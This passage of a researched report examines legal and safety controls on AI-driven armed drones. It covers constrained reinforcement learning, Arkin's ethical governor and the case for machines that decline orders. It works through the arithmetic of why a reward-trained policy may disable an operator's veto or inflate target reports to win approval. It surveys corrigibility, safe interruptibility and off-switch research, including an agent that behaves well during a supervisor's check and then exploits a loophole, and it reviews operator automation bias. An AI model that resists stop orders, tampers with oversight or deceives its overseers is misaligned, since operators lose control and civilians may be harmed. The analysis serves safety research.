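| Lose 20 points for each ambulance hit | Holds fire (10 − 20 = −10) | Attacks (100 − 20 = 80) |
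| Hit at most 0.05 ambulances per flight on average | Holds fire | Attacks (1 flight in 20 is exactly 0.05) |
| Never hit an ambulance | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The reward for target B outweighs the 20-point penalty for hitting an ambulance. A designer who knows the largest available reward can set the penalty above it, so that the penalty works as a ban. However, if a drone can't tell ambulances from trucks, a heavier penalty also makes it hold fire against more trucks. A very heavy penalty can stop a policy from learning its task at all, as it did in Huang and Ontañón's harvesting game.

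The second row of the table is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost function, which scores undesirable events separately from the reward, and a budget, d. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

In the example, each ambulance hit counts as 1 toward the limit d, which is 0.05. The best policy uses the whole allowance on target B, because attacking target A would use just as much of it for a tenth of the reward. The constraint limits how often the drone hits ambulances but lets it use the permitted violations on the most valuable targets, which a commander who had banned such strikes would not accept as compliance.

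Setting d to zero would fix this in principle. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means no violations on any flight that can occur. But training usually enforces the budget through a multiplier, λ, and maximises

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

The algorithm adjusts the penalty λ automatically, raising it when the average cost is over budget. Any value between 10 and 100 would produce the behaviour in the second row. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that with neural networks this method doesn't guarantee even the average. It also can't distinguish between two policies with the same average cost, however unevenly the cost is spread across episodes. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, so its average is 10. It meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four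 times the budget.

They then measured the size of this effect in trained policies. Simulated robots had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a hazard penalty limit of 25 per episode. One standard algorithm averaged a penalty of 19 on the simplest task, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across five algorithms and three tasks, the penalty in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Under stricter constraints, robots in the courses with many hazards earned almost no reward, and their worst episodes still far exceeded the limit.

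On two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget while keeping the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. If the same holds for weapons, which they did not test, constraints would work best where lawful targets are plentiful and far from civilians. Where targets and civilians are mixed, a properly constrained policy might hardly attack at all. The law requires that restraint when no lawful attack is available, although an engineer would probably consider the training run a failure.

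The ban in the third row is what the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a state-wise constraint, a hard limit that the policy must satisfy at every step. It fits the principle of distinction much better, because the ICRC holds that every strike must comply with the law, so a good record on other flights can't make up for an unlawful one. Proportionality resembles a penalty in the reward function because it weighs harm against advantage, but the law has never set a numerical ratio between the two.

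Because sensors are imperfect, a drone that must have no chance of hitting an ambulance could never fire, so even a ban requires somebody to decide what chance is small enough to ignore. The rule then forbids every attack on what the software recognises as an ambulance, but it still allows an attack that might hit a real one if the estimated chance is below that threshold.

### The ethical governor

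The best-known design for a separate legal veto is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech built in simulation in 2009. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
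2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission, while others belong to the current one. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's rules require force against this kind of target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
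5. It estimates the civilian harm from each available way of attacking and selects the least harmful. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.
6. If it has blocked the attack, it reports the rule responsible, so that a person or the planning software can choose something else.

In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

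The governor treats distinction and proportionality differently. It forbids any attack that violates its list of prohibitions, however important the target. For proportionality, it checks the harm estimate against a table that sets out how much civilian harm is acceptable at each of five levels of military importance. At the highest level, the table permits even high collateral damage. Arkin's group described the table's values as purely hypothetical. In a real system, whoever filled in the table would be making the proportionality judgement in advance, for places and people they had never observed.

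A governor could be added to a learned policy without retraining it, and has much the same effect as the action masks described earlier. It also has the same weakness. In the demonstrations, the control software was set to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor held it back. If the governor had failed, or if nobody had marked the cemetery on the map, the attack would have gone ahead. The design assumes that the drone can identify its targets accurately and estimate how certain it is. Arkin's group expected this to become possible but didn't demonstrate it.

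### The case for machines that decline orders

A governor that blocks an attack may be refusing a person's order. Alexandra Coman and David Aha, who write about "AI rebel agents", are among the researchers who think some capacity for refusal makes autonomous systems safer. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that most cooperative AI systems are rigidly obedient even when obeying is unsafe. Mirsky's model for a better assistant is a guide dog that won't lead its handler into traffic. Thomas Arnold, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz add that a machine must be able to understand and follow orders before its refusal can count as deliberate. Otherwise a refusal is hard to distinguish from a malfunction, such as the unexplained retreats in the Swiss simulations.

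The law of war also requires soldiers to halt some attacks they have been ordered to make. Quéguiner describes a tank driver with orders to destroy a bridge who finds a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver may not assume that the planners took the crowd into account, and must at least suspend the attack. Soldiers can't escape responsibility by saying that they followed orders. A weapon that always obeys therefore removes a safeguard that the law relies on.

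Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the guide dog's situation mathematically. A leader proposes an action and a follower either obeys or refuses. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but among the rest, only the follower can tell which are harmful. The follower earns 1 point for refusing a harmful action and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one. They show that if both players choose optimally, the pair reaches the goal whenever a safe route exists, and that the follower needs no reward for reaching it. If this carried over to weapons, designers could build a refusal system without teaching it anything about the mission.

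Their follower always knows which actions are harmful, but a drone would have to estimate this. If q is the chance that an order is harmful, refusing earns q − (1 − q) on average and obeying earns −q, so refusing is better only when q is above one third. With these rewards, a follower would carry out an order that it rated 30% likely to cause harm. A designer could change the rewards to lower that threshold, but the follower would then refuse more harmless orders.

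The game also has what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, situations where no available action leads to the goal. The follower can stay there indefinitely, collecting a point each time it refuses a harmful proposal. They warn that this is especially dangerous with real systems, which make mistakes and might eventually obey a harmful proposal.

A larger difference is that harmful actions in the game hurt the leader, who therefore has good reason to welcome a refusal. An unlawful attack hurts someone else, and the commander may want it to go ahead, so the proof that both sides benefit from disobedience doesn't cover it.

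### Objections and replies

Most critics start with whether a machine can recognize people it must not attack. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has opposed lethal autonomous targeting since before 2010, argues that machines lack the necessary sensors and a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write down. The ICRC, citing the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes a similar point about surrender, which soldiers have no single agreed way to signal. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) said it was hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on the wounded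 and surrendering.

Arkin replies that soldiers make these mistakes too, and that machines may make fewer in future. The governor also blocks an attack on any target classified with less than a set level of certainty. This protects people only if the software assigns low certainty when it should. The threshold does not protect a surrendering soldier whom the software classifies as a fighter with high certainty.

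A better reply, at least for a veto added to an existing weapon, is that the veto can only cancel attacks. Even if it recognised only half of all ambulances, fewer would be hit than without it. The argument fails if the veto changes how people use the weapon. A commander who trusts it may send the drone into a town that would otherwise have been off limits, where the drone could hit more ambulances than it would have without the veto.

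Proportionality raises a different objection, which better sensors wouldn't resolve. The ICRC says that the judgements behind the law are qualitative and that no formula can fully replace them. The drone also lacks some of the information it would need. If an army wants to stop an advance by destroying every bridge over a river, destroying one bridge may look disproportionate to the pilot who attacks it, although the operation as a whole is lawful. The people who planned the operation can better judge its military advantage.

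However, suspending an attack takes less judgement than deciding whether it is proportionate. The tank driver only has to notice a crowd that the order didn't mention, stop, and ask, without calculating the value of the bridge. Software could do something similar by comparing what it detects with what the planners assumed and suspending the attack if the two differ too much. It would still have to recognise the crowd and have a link to someone who can answer, but it wouldn't have to put a value on the people under the bridge. This seems the most promising version of a legal abort, although planners would have to write down their assumptions in far more detail than they would for a soldier.

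A refusal that nobody can explain could also weaken command. If a drone breaks off and its operator can't tell whether it detected an ambulance or had a software fault, the operator can't decide whether to send another. Officers may stop relying on such a weapon or find ways around the refusal. The governor addresses this by naming the rule that blocked the attack. A neural network that had only learned to avoid ambulances would have no such rule to report. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a companion system, the responsibility advisor, and consider what happens if operators can override the machine. An override keeps the final decision with a person, but it also lets that person order the unlawful attack. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which might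 discourage soldiers from illegal attacks.

Sparrow's best-known objection, from 2007, would apply even to a machine that recognised everything correctly. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises it as the claim that using an autonomous weapon is wrong if the machine isn't a moral agent and nobody can justly answer for what it does. To address this, the governor is designed to permit an attack only after a person has accepted responsibility. The ICRC also insists that commanders remain accountable. It is harder to say whether that is fair, because a commander who accepted responsibility for a veto system may have had no way to predict the case in which it failed.

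### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Arkin's 2009 demonstrations are still the clearest cases of a simulated armed drone withholding an attack on legal grounds, but his group wrote both the rules and the scenarios. Newer work has mostly tested parts of the problem.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon may fire only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets and its classifier is at least 88% accurate overall. A classifier that meets this threshold can still be wrong about more than half of the vehicles it identifies as military. If one vehicle in ten is military and the classifier is right 88% of the time about both kinds, then out of 100 vehicles it will correctly flag about 9 military ones and wrongly flag about 11 civilian ones. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming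 that no known civilians are in the area, which also removes most of the need for a legal abort.

In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every language model tested as an adviser to commanders selected civilian targets, and the models tolerated more harm to civilians late in a conflict than early on. Those models are now more than a year old. They also chose targets for a command staff rather than flying an aircraft, so the results are more relevant to advisory systems than to drones.

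The most relevant test comes from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark for the ethical performance of autonomous systems. A simulated quadcopter searched an area for military assets such as a mobile radar, and marked targets instead of firing at them. The team varied the number of civilians, their distance from the targets and how well hidden things were to create 215 versions of the mission. They scored the drone separately on recognising civilians, recognising enemies, completing the mission and not marking targets close to bystanders.

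The drone classified civilians and their vehicles correctly and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets with bystanders nearby, even in the easier versions of the test. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

Recognition, the ability critics doubt most, therefore did not fail here. The paper lists the conditions for engaging a target: enough confidence in the detection, sightings from several angles, and the same label in consecutive frames. None of them concerns who is standing next to the target. The drone had the information it needed to hold back, but apparently no rule that used it. A check like the governor's might well have corrected this, and a test that measured only mission success would not have revealed the problem.

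## Will a reward-trained policy accept an order to stop?

An operator may need to stop an armed drone for a reason its software can't observe, such as a ceasefire. In 2023 a US Air Force officer told a London audience that a simulated drone had killed the person who gave it such orders, but no such test had taken place. The story still raises the question of whether reward training gives software an incentive to resist such orders.

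### Colonel Hamilton's story

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reproduces the Royal Aeronautical Society's account of a talk at its conference in May. The speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In that account, a drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but an operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes said no. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

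The story spread quickly, and on June 2 the society published a correction. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) had no details of where the thought experiment came from.

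The episode is therefore not evidence of how any trained system behaves. But Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That claim is about incentives and can be tested with simple arithmetic.

If every strike in the story needs the operator's approval, the drone can earn nothing more once the operator is dead, because nobody can give that approval. The War Zone raised much the same problem when it asked whether the software had somehow rewritten the rule requiring human input. The story makes sense only if the drone may fire unless somebody objects, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop.

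### The price of a veto

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys, and its operator vetoes 30% of targets. The drone can disable the veto at the start of the mission for a one-time penalty of 50 points. With 10 targets, obeying earns 70 points on average and disabling the veto earns 100 − 50 = 50. With 20 targets, obeying earns 140 on average and disabling the veto earns 200 − 50 = 150.

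Disabling the veto earns an average of 3 extra points per target, so the gain exceeds the penalty from the 17th target onwards. A designer can raise the penalty, but without discounting, the gain will exceed any fixed penalty if the mission is long enough. Discounting delays this, because the penalty comes first and the extra points come later. If each target counts for 5% less than the one before, the gain exceeds the penalty only from the 35th target. At 10% less, the extra points can never total more than 30, so they never exceed the penalty.

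Hamilton's reasoning is therefore sound, though incomplete. With the same reward function, a one-off penalty can make obedience the better choice on a short mission but not on a long one.

The obvious fix is to score only authorised strikes. A drone that disables the veto then loses 50 points and earns nothing, while one that obeys still earns 140 over 20 targets. The drone scores highest when its operator is alive, in contact and approving strikes.

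Each veto that becomes an approval is worth 10 points, so a policy that also writes the reports on which the operator decides can gain by making targets look more certain than they are. Over 20 requests, raising approvals from 70% to 90% would earn it 180 points instead of 140. This could happen even if the policy had no concept of deception, because training strengthens whatever reports win approval. A designer could deduct points for approved strikes that turn out to be wrong, which is easy in a simulator that records what each target really was. It is safer to have separate software write the reports and give it none of the points.

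### What the story needs

None of this can happen unless the policy is able to affect the operator or the link and has learned that doing so increases its reward. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar point about any system that treats its goal as settled. Such a system will do worse, by its own measure, if somebody may overrule it, but it has an incentive to weaken the veto only if some available action would do so at a net gain.

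The published combat simulators described in earlier sections don't appear to meet the first condition. Fu and Yang's drone and the Brazilian F-16s can only steer and change speed. The Swiss aircraft can also fire, and can shoot down teammates, but no teammate has a veto. An operator reviews the choices of Palmas's drone-defence software, but only after training, and is not part of the simulated world. Other simulators, especially classified ones, may differ.

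The second condition is also hard to meet. A policy that learns by trial and error would have to disable the veto by accident during training, probably many times, and on missions long enough for the extra points to exceed the penalty. It can't learn this in a simulator that has no operator. Software with broad general knowledge might work it out without trials, and researchers who worry about shutdown mostly have such systems in mind. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say in *Corrigibility* that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, but that difficulties start when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider interfering with the button.

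Today's combat policies seem much more likely to fail for a mundane reason. A policy that never received a stop order in training may carry on when engineers add one to its observations, because that input never affected its score.

### An off switch on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy simulation that does meet both conditions. An agent moves around a small grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 point per step. The direct route crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, which can take up to 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route slightly longer.

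An interrupted run loses about 100 points, so the detour to press the button is well worth taking. Of the two learning algorithms tested, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored both the button and the interruptions. Both agents had the same reward function, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether a policy learns to resist interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, predicted a difference of this kind. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors.

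Orseau and Armstrong recommend that designers treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in the world like rain, and choose a learning method whose estimates aren't biased by the interruptions. Q-learning, on which Rainbow builds, values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, including any that a person forced on the robot. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if no interruption will ever happen again. Standard Sarsa does not, but a small change to its update rule fixes this. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data instead is likely to introduce another bias.

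The proof for Q-learning has conditions that matter for combat. It assumes a finite number of fully observed states and requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. Stop orders must also sometimes fail during learning, though less often over time, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place never learns what lies beyond it. These failures are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable with a live weapon.

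Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safe in the same way. These methods include PPO, the algorithm that scored highest in the Brazilian simulator. Teams add another difficulty, since interrupting one aircraft also changes what its teammates experience and learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents that learn at once.

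Even where the guarantee holds, it only keeps the policy from learning to avoid interruptions, so something else still has to carry out the stop. A policy that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for an interruption, for example by keeping enough fuel for an early recall. Orseau and Armstrong say that preparing for a scheduled interruption may need a completely different solution.

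Langlois and Everitt (2021) later tested a wider range of methods in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They found that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the exact quantity it is designed to optimise. Earlier work had attributed the difference to whether a method learns from its own current behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn the best policy while following another, as Q-learning can. They also found that this distinction doesn't predict the result, because one version of Sarsa ignores overrides and another learns to avoid them.

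In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the reward had a loophole, and a supervisor checked the policy in simulation before allowing it to act. Q-learning tried to exploit the loophole openly, and the supervisor stopped it every time. A method that maximised reward more directly learned to behave well during the check and exploit the loophole afterwards. This method earned more, so a designer who compared only the scores would choose it, but Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable because it exposes the faulty reward.

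Ignoring overrides has a drawback too. In another test, the agent could pick up a small reward that made most of its later movements random. The methods that left the off switch alone took the reward, while those that avoided the reward disabled the switch. If a drone's software treats damage to its controls like an operator's override, a method that ignores one will also ignore the other. Designers can sometimes avoid this by modelling damage as part of the world and overrides separately.

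### Paying a policy to obey

Designers could also make obedience worth as much as disobedience. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it, despite any incentive to resist. They set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't try to cause the press.
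4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The veto example shows why the second and third requirements pull against each other. Suppose the drone earns c points each time it obeys a veto. Over N targets, disabling the veto then gains

0.3N(10 − c) − 50

With c at 0, this is the original example. With c at 10, a vetoed target is worth as much as a destroyed one, and disabling the veto loses 50 points however long the mission lasts. With c at 12, a vetoed target is worth more than a destroyed one, so the drone gains by proposing targets that no operator would approve. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that a system can gain by preventing shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, and by provoking shutdown if the reward is too high.

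The balance is also hard to keep. A strike uses ammunition and risks the aircraft, so it is worth less than 10 points, by an amount that changes during the flight. A technique called utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward for stopping so that it always exactly matches what continuing would have been worth. The policy then has no reason to give up reward to make a stop more or less likely, but Soares and colleagues found two faults in the technique.

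An indifferent system won't give up any reward to keep its off switch working. If a drone has to burn extra fuel to stay within radio range of its operator, and nothing else in its reward makes contact worthwhile, it will let the link drop. This violates the spirit of the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues' own example is a system that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project and won't give up any reward to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

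A system compensated for being shut down can also gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The system could set up a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It would then continue only after heads, which makes continuing worth 10. The compensation makes stopping worth 10 as well, so the system scores 10 either way, even though the odds of heads haven't changed.

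Soares and colleagues also reject the approach of Hamilton's imaginary trainers, who added a penalty for each kind of resistance. A penalty leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the system gains by finding a form of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. In Hamilton's story, the penalty covered attacks on the operator but not on the tower. Clark draws the same distinction in general terms, arguing that a goal that includes the overseers' welfare gives a system reason not to harm them, but no reason to preserve their power to overrule it.

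*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of problems that includes those where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. A policy that can only steer and fire can't do this, so the result doesn't rule out a corrigible reward for a simple combat drone. But it does suggest that designers shouldn't expect the same reward to keep working as they give the software more to do.

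### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to accept a stop. The robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what that value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a drone's proposed strike is worth +10 if the target is a military truck (probability 0.6) and −20 if it is an ambulance (probability 0.4). Striking at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which vehicle it is, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows a strike on the truck and stops a strike on the ambulance. The drone does best to leave the off switch alone, since the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

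Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and so does its tolerance for human error. The table keeps the same payoffs and adds a human who makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate:

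| Robot's confidence that the strike is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting is best only if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No error rate is low enough |

At 60% confidence, a robot with a very unreliable supervisor should switch itself off. At 90% and above, it should act without asking. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and is worse off waiting for one who ever makes mistakes. This is a problem for weapons, because operators do make mistakes, and software can be very confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They use a more realistic model of error, in which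 people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and error.

A bigger obstacle is that this game doesn't describe an ordinary combat policy, whose reward function is fixed and whose training doesn't teach it to treat a veto as evidence about what the reward should have been. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot treats the human's decision as a random event, waiting for that decision is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. The veto example has this flaw because a vetoed target would still have scored 10, so the operator's veto is no more informative to the policy than the lightning in the mission-abort models.

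*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a related objection, that the off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to serve human interests. Building such a system is an unsolved problem. Making a robot more uncertain doesn't solve it, because too much uncertainty makes the robot useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

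In the off-switch game, the human also has all the relevant information, whereas a drone may detect something its operator can't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a well-aligned system to resist shutdown. If a drone's sensors show that a missile launcher is about to fire, and the operator's picture is ten seconds old, ignoring a stop order might save lives. But the drone has to obey a stop order even when it estimates that continuing would be better, and in those cases resistance might be the best move in the off-switch game.

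### How much of this applies to drones?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the general arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown show as much as their supporters think. Staying switched on may help a system reach one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. Whether the system resists depends on its goals and how much weight each has. Thorstad also reviews shutdown tests on language models. Some models resisted, but they did so far less often, or not at all, once their instructions were clear.

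Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, a much larger question than whether a drone will obey, but the point about weights also applies to drones. In the veto example, the reward function gives obedience no value of its own, so disobeying earns more on a long mission. Deducting 11 points for every vetoed target the drone attacks, in addition to the 50 for disabling the veto, would make obeying earn more on a mission of any length. A designer can calculate this in advance because the example has only one kind of disobedience and the simulator always detects it. On real missions, a drone can disobey in more than one way, and some disobedience will go undetected.

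Thorstad also complains that the proposed solutions reduce performance. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same criticism of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which a system compares only outcomes of equal duration and so has no reason to give up reward to keep running longer. This might help with an order to end a mission, but it would do little for a veto. Vetoing a few targets needn't shorten the mission, so the system would still score 150 by disabling the veto and 140 by leaving it in place.

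### Keeping the stop outside the policy

The most practical answer is to use controls that don't depend on the policy's incentives. The War Zone asked why the imaginary drone lost points for attacking its own side when its designers could have blocked such attacks. It also suggested a separate switch that cuts off weapons, sensors or propulsion directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that AI agents in general have stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. It also recommends graduated responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to shutting it down.

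For a drone, this could be a switch that disables the weapons on the operator's order. Like the overrides described earlier, it would work regardless of what the policy had learned. The policy's incentives still matter if it keeps learning while people use the switch, because it could learn to avoid situations where they use it, like the robot that stays indoors. Freezing the policy before deployment prevents this but doesn't remove behavior it learned in the simulator.

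Designers must also decide what "stop" means. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine halfway through constructing a building should drop its controls at once, which might endanger people nearby. Similarly, cutting a drone's engine over a town could be worse than letting it fly on. Holding fire, circling and returning to base are different orders, and each needs its own safe procedure. The Singapore document also recommends that operators be able to reverse an agent's actions where necessary, but nobody can reverse a strike, so the order has to arrive before the drone fires, unless the weapon can still be diverted.

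## How well do human operators supervise and intervene?

A stop switch outside the policy is only useful if an operator notices a problem, decides that a usually reliable system is wrong, and presses the switch before the weapon fires. Experiments and accident inquiries suggest that people often fail to do this, even when they have full authority to intervene.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention that comes from watching a system that rarely needs help. An American general described the problem for air-defence crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed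 by one minute of panic".

When an operator supervises a drone with a stop button, the main danger is failing to press it when needed (an error of omission), because the drone carries on if the operator does nothing. The best-known experiments, however, mostly test errors of commission, in which the operator takes a wrong action.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then chose again and either fired a missile or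 withdrew. They received no feedback on whether they had been right.

| | Experiment 1: 135 people, in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

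There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. In the first experiment, roughly 72% of its objections were therefore wrong. Participants couldn't know this because, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible, they got no feedback on its record. Their average confidence in their own first answers was also only about 55%, and accepting a second opinion in that position wasn't foolish. The experiments therefore show that people tend to trust a robot when they have no evidence that it is unreliable, not that they ignore such evidence. An operator who never learns whether past strikes hit the right targets is in much the same position.

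The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a lifelike humanoid on a screen, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box. They were less willing to change a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is mildly reassuring. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their memory task doesn't resemble real targeting, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers and police.

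### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to an operator's job. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries either 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

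They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed. Holbrook and colleagues' much higher figures exclude those rounds. With them included, their participants changed their answers about 30% and 35% of the time.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, half the advice was correct, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the lower rate in the most experienced group could reflect either better judgement or more stubbornness. There is some evidence for better judgement, because among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those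 with more AI background used the advice more accurately.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for skill and background. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the comparison group.

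The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading. Only half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials counted as rejections roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the participant was right from the start, the AI agreed, and there was nothing to change.

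Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training caused the cadets' better results, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. The experiment also doesn't measure errors of omission, as the paper acknowledges. It took about 12 minutes and asked participants to reconsider after every piece of advice, whereas an operator may have to notice a problem unprompted after hours without incident.

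### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

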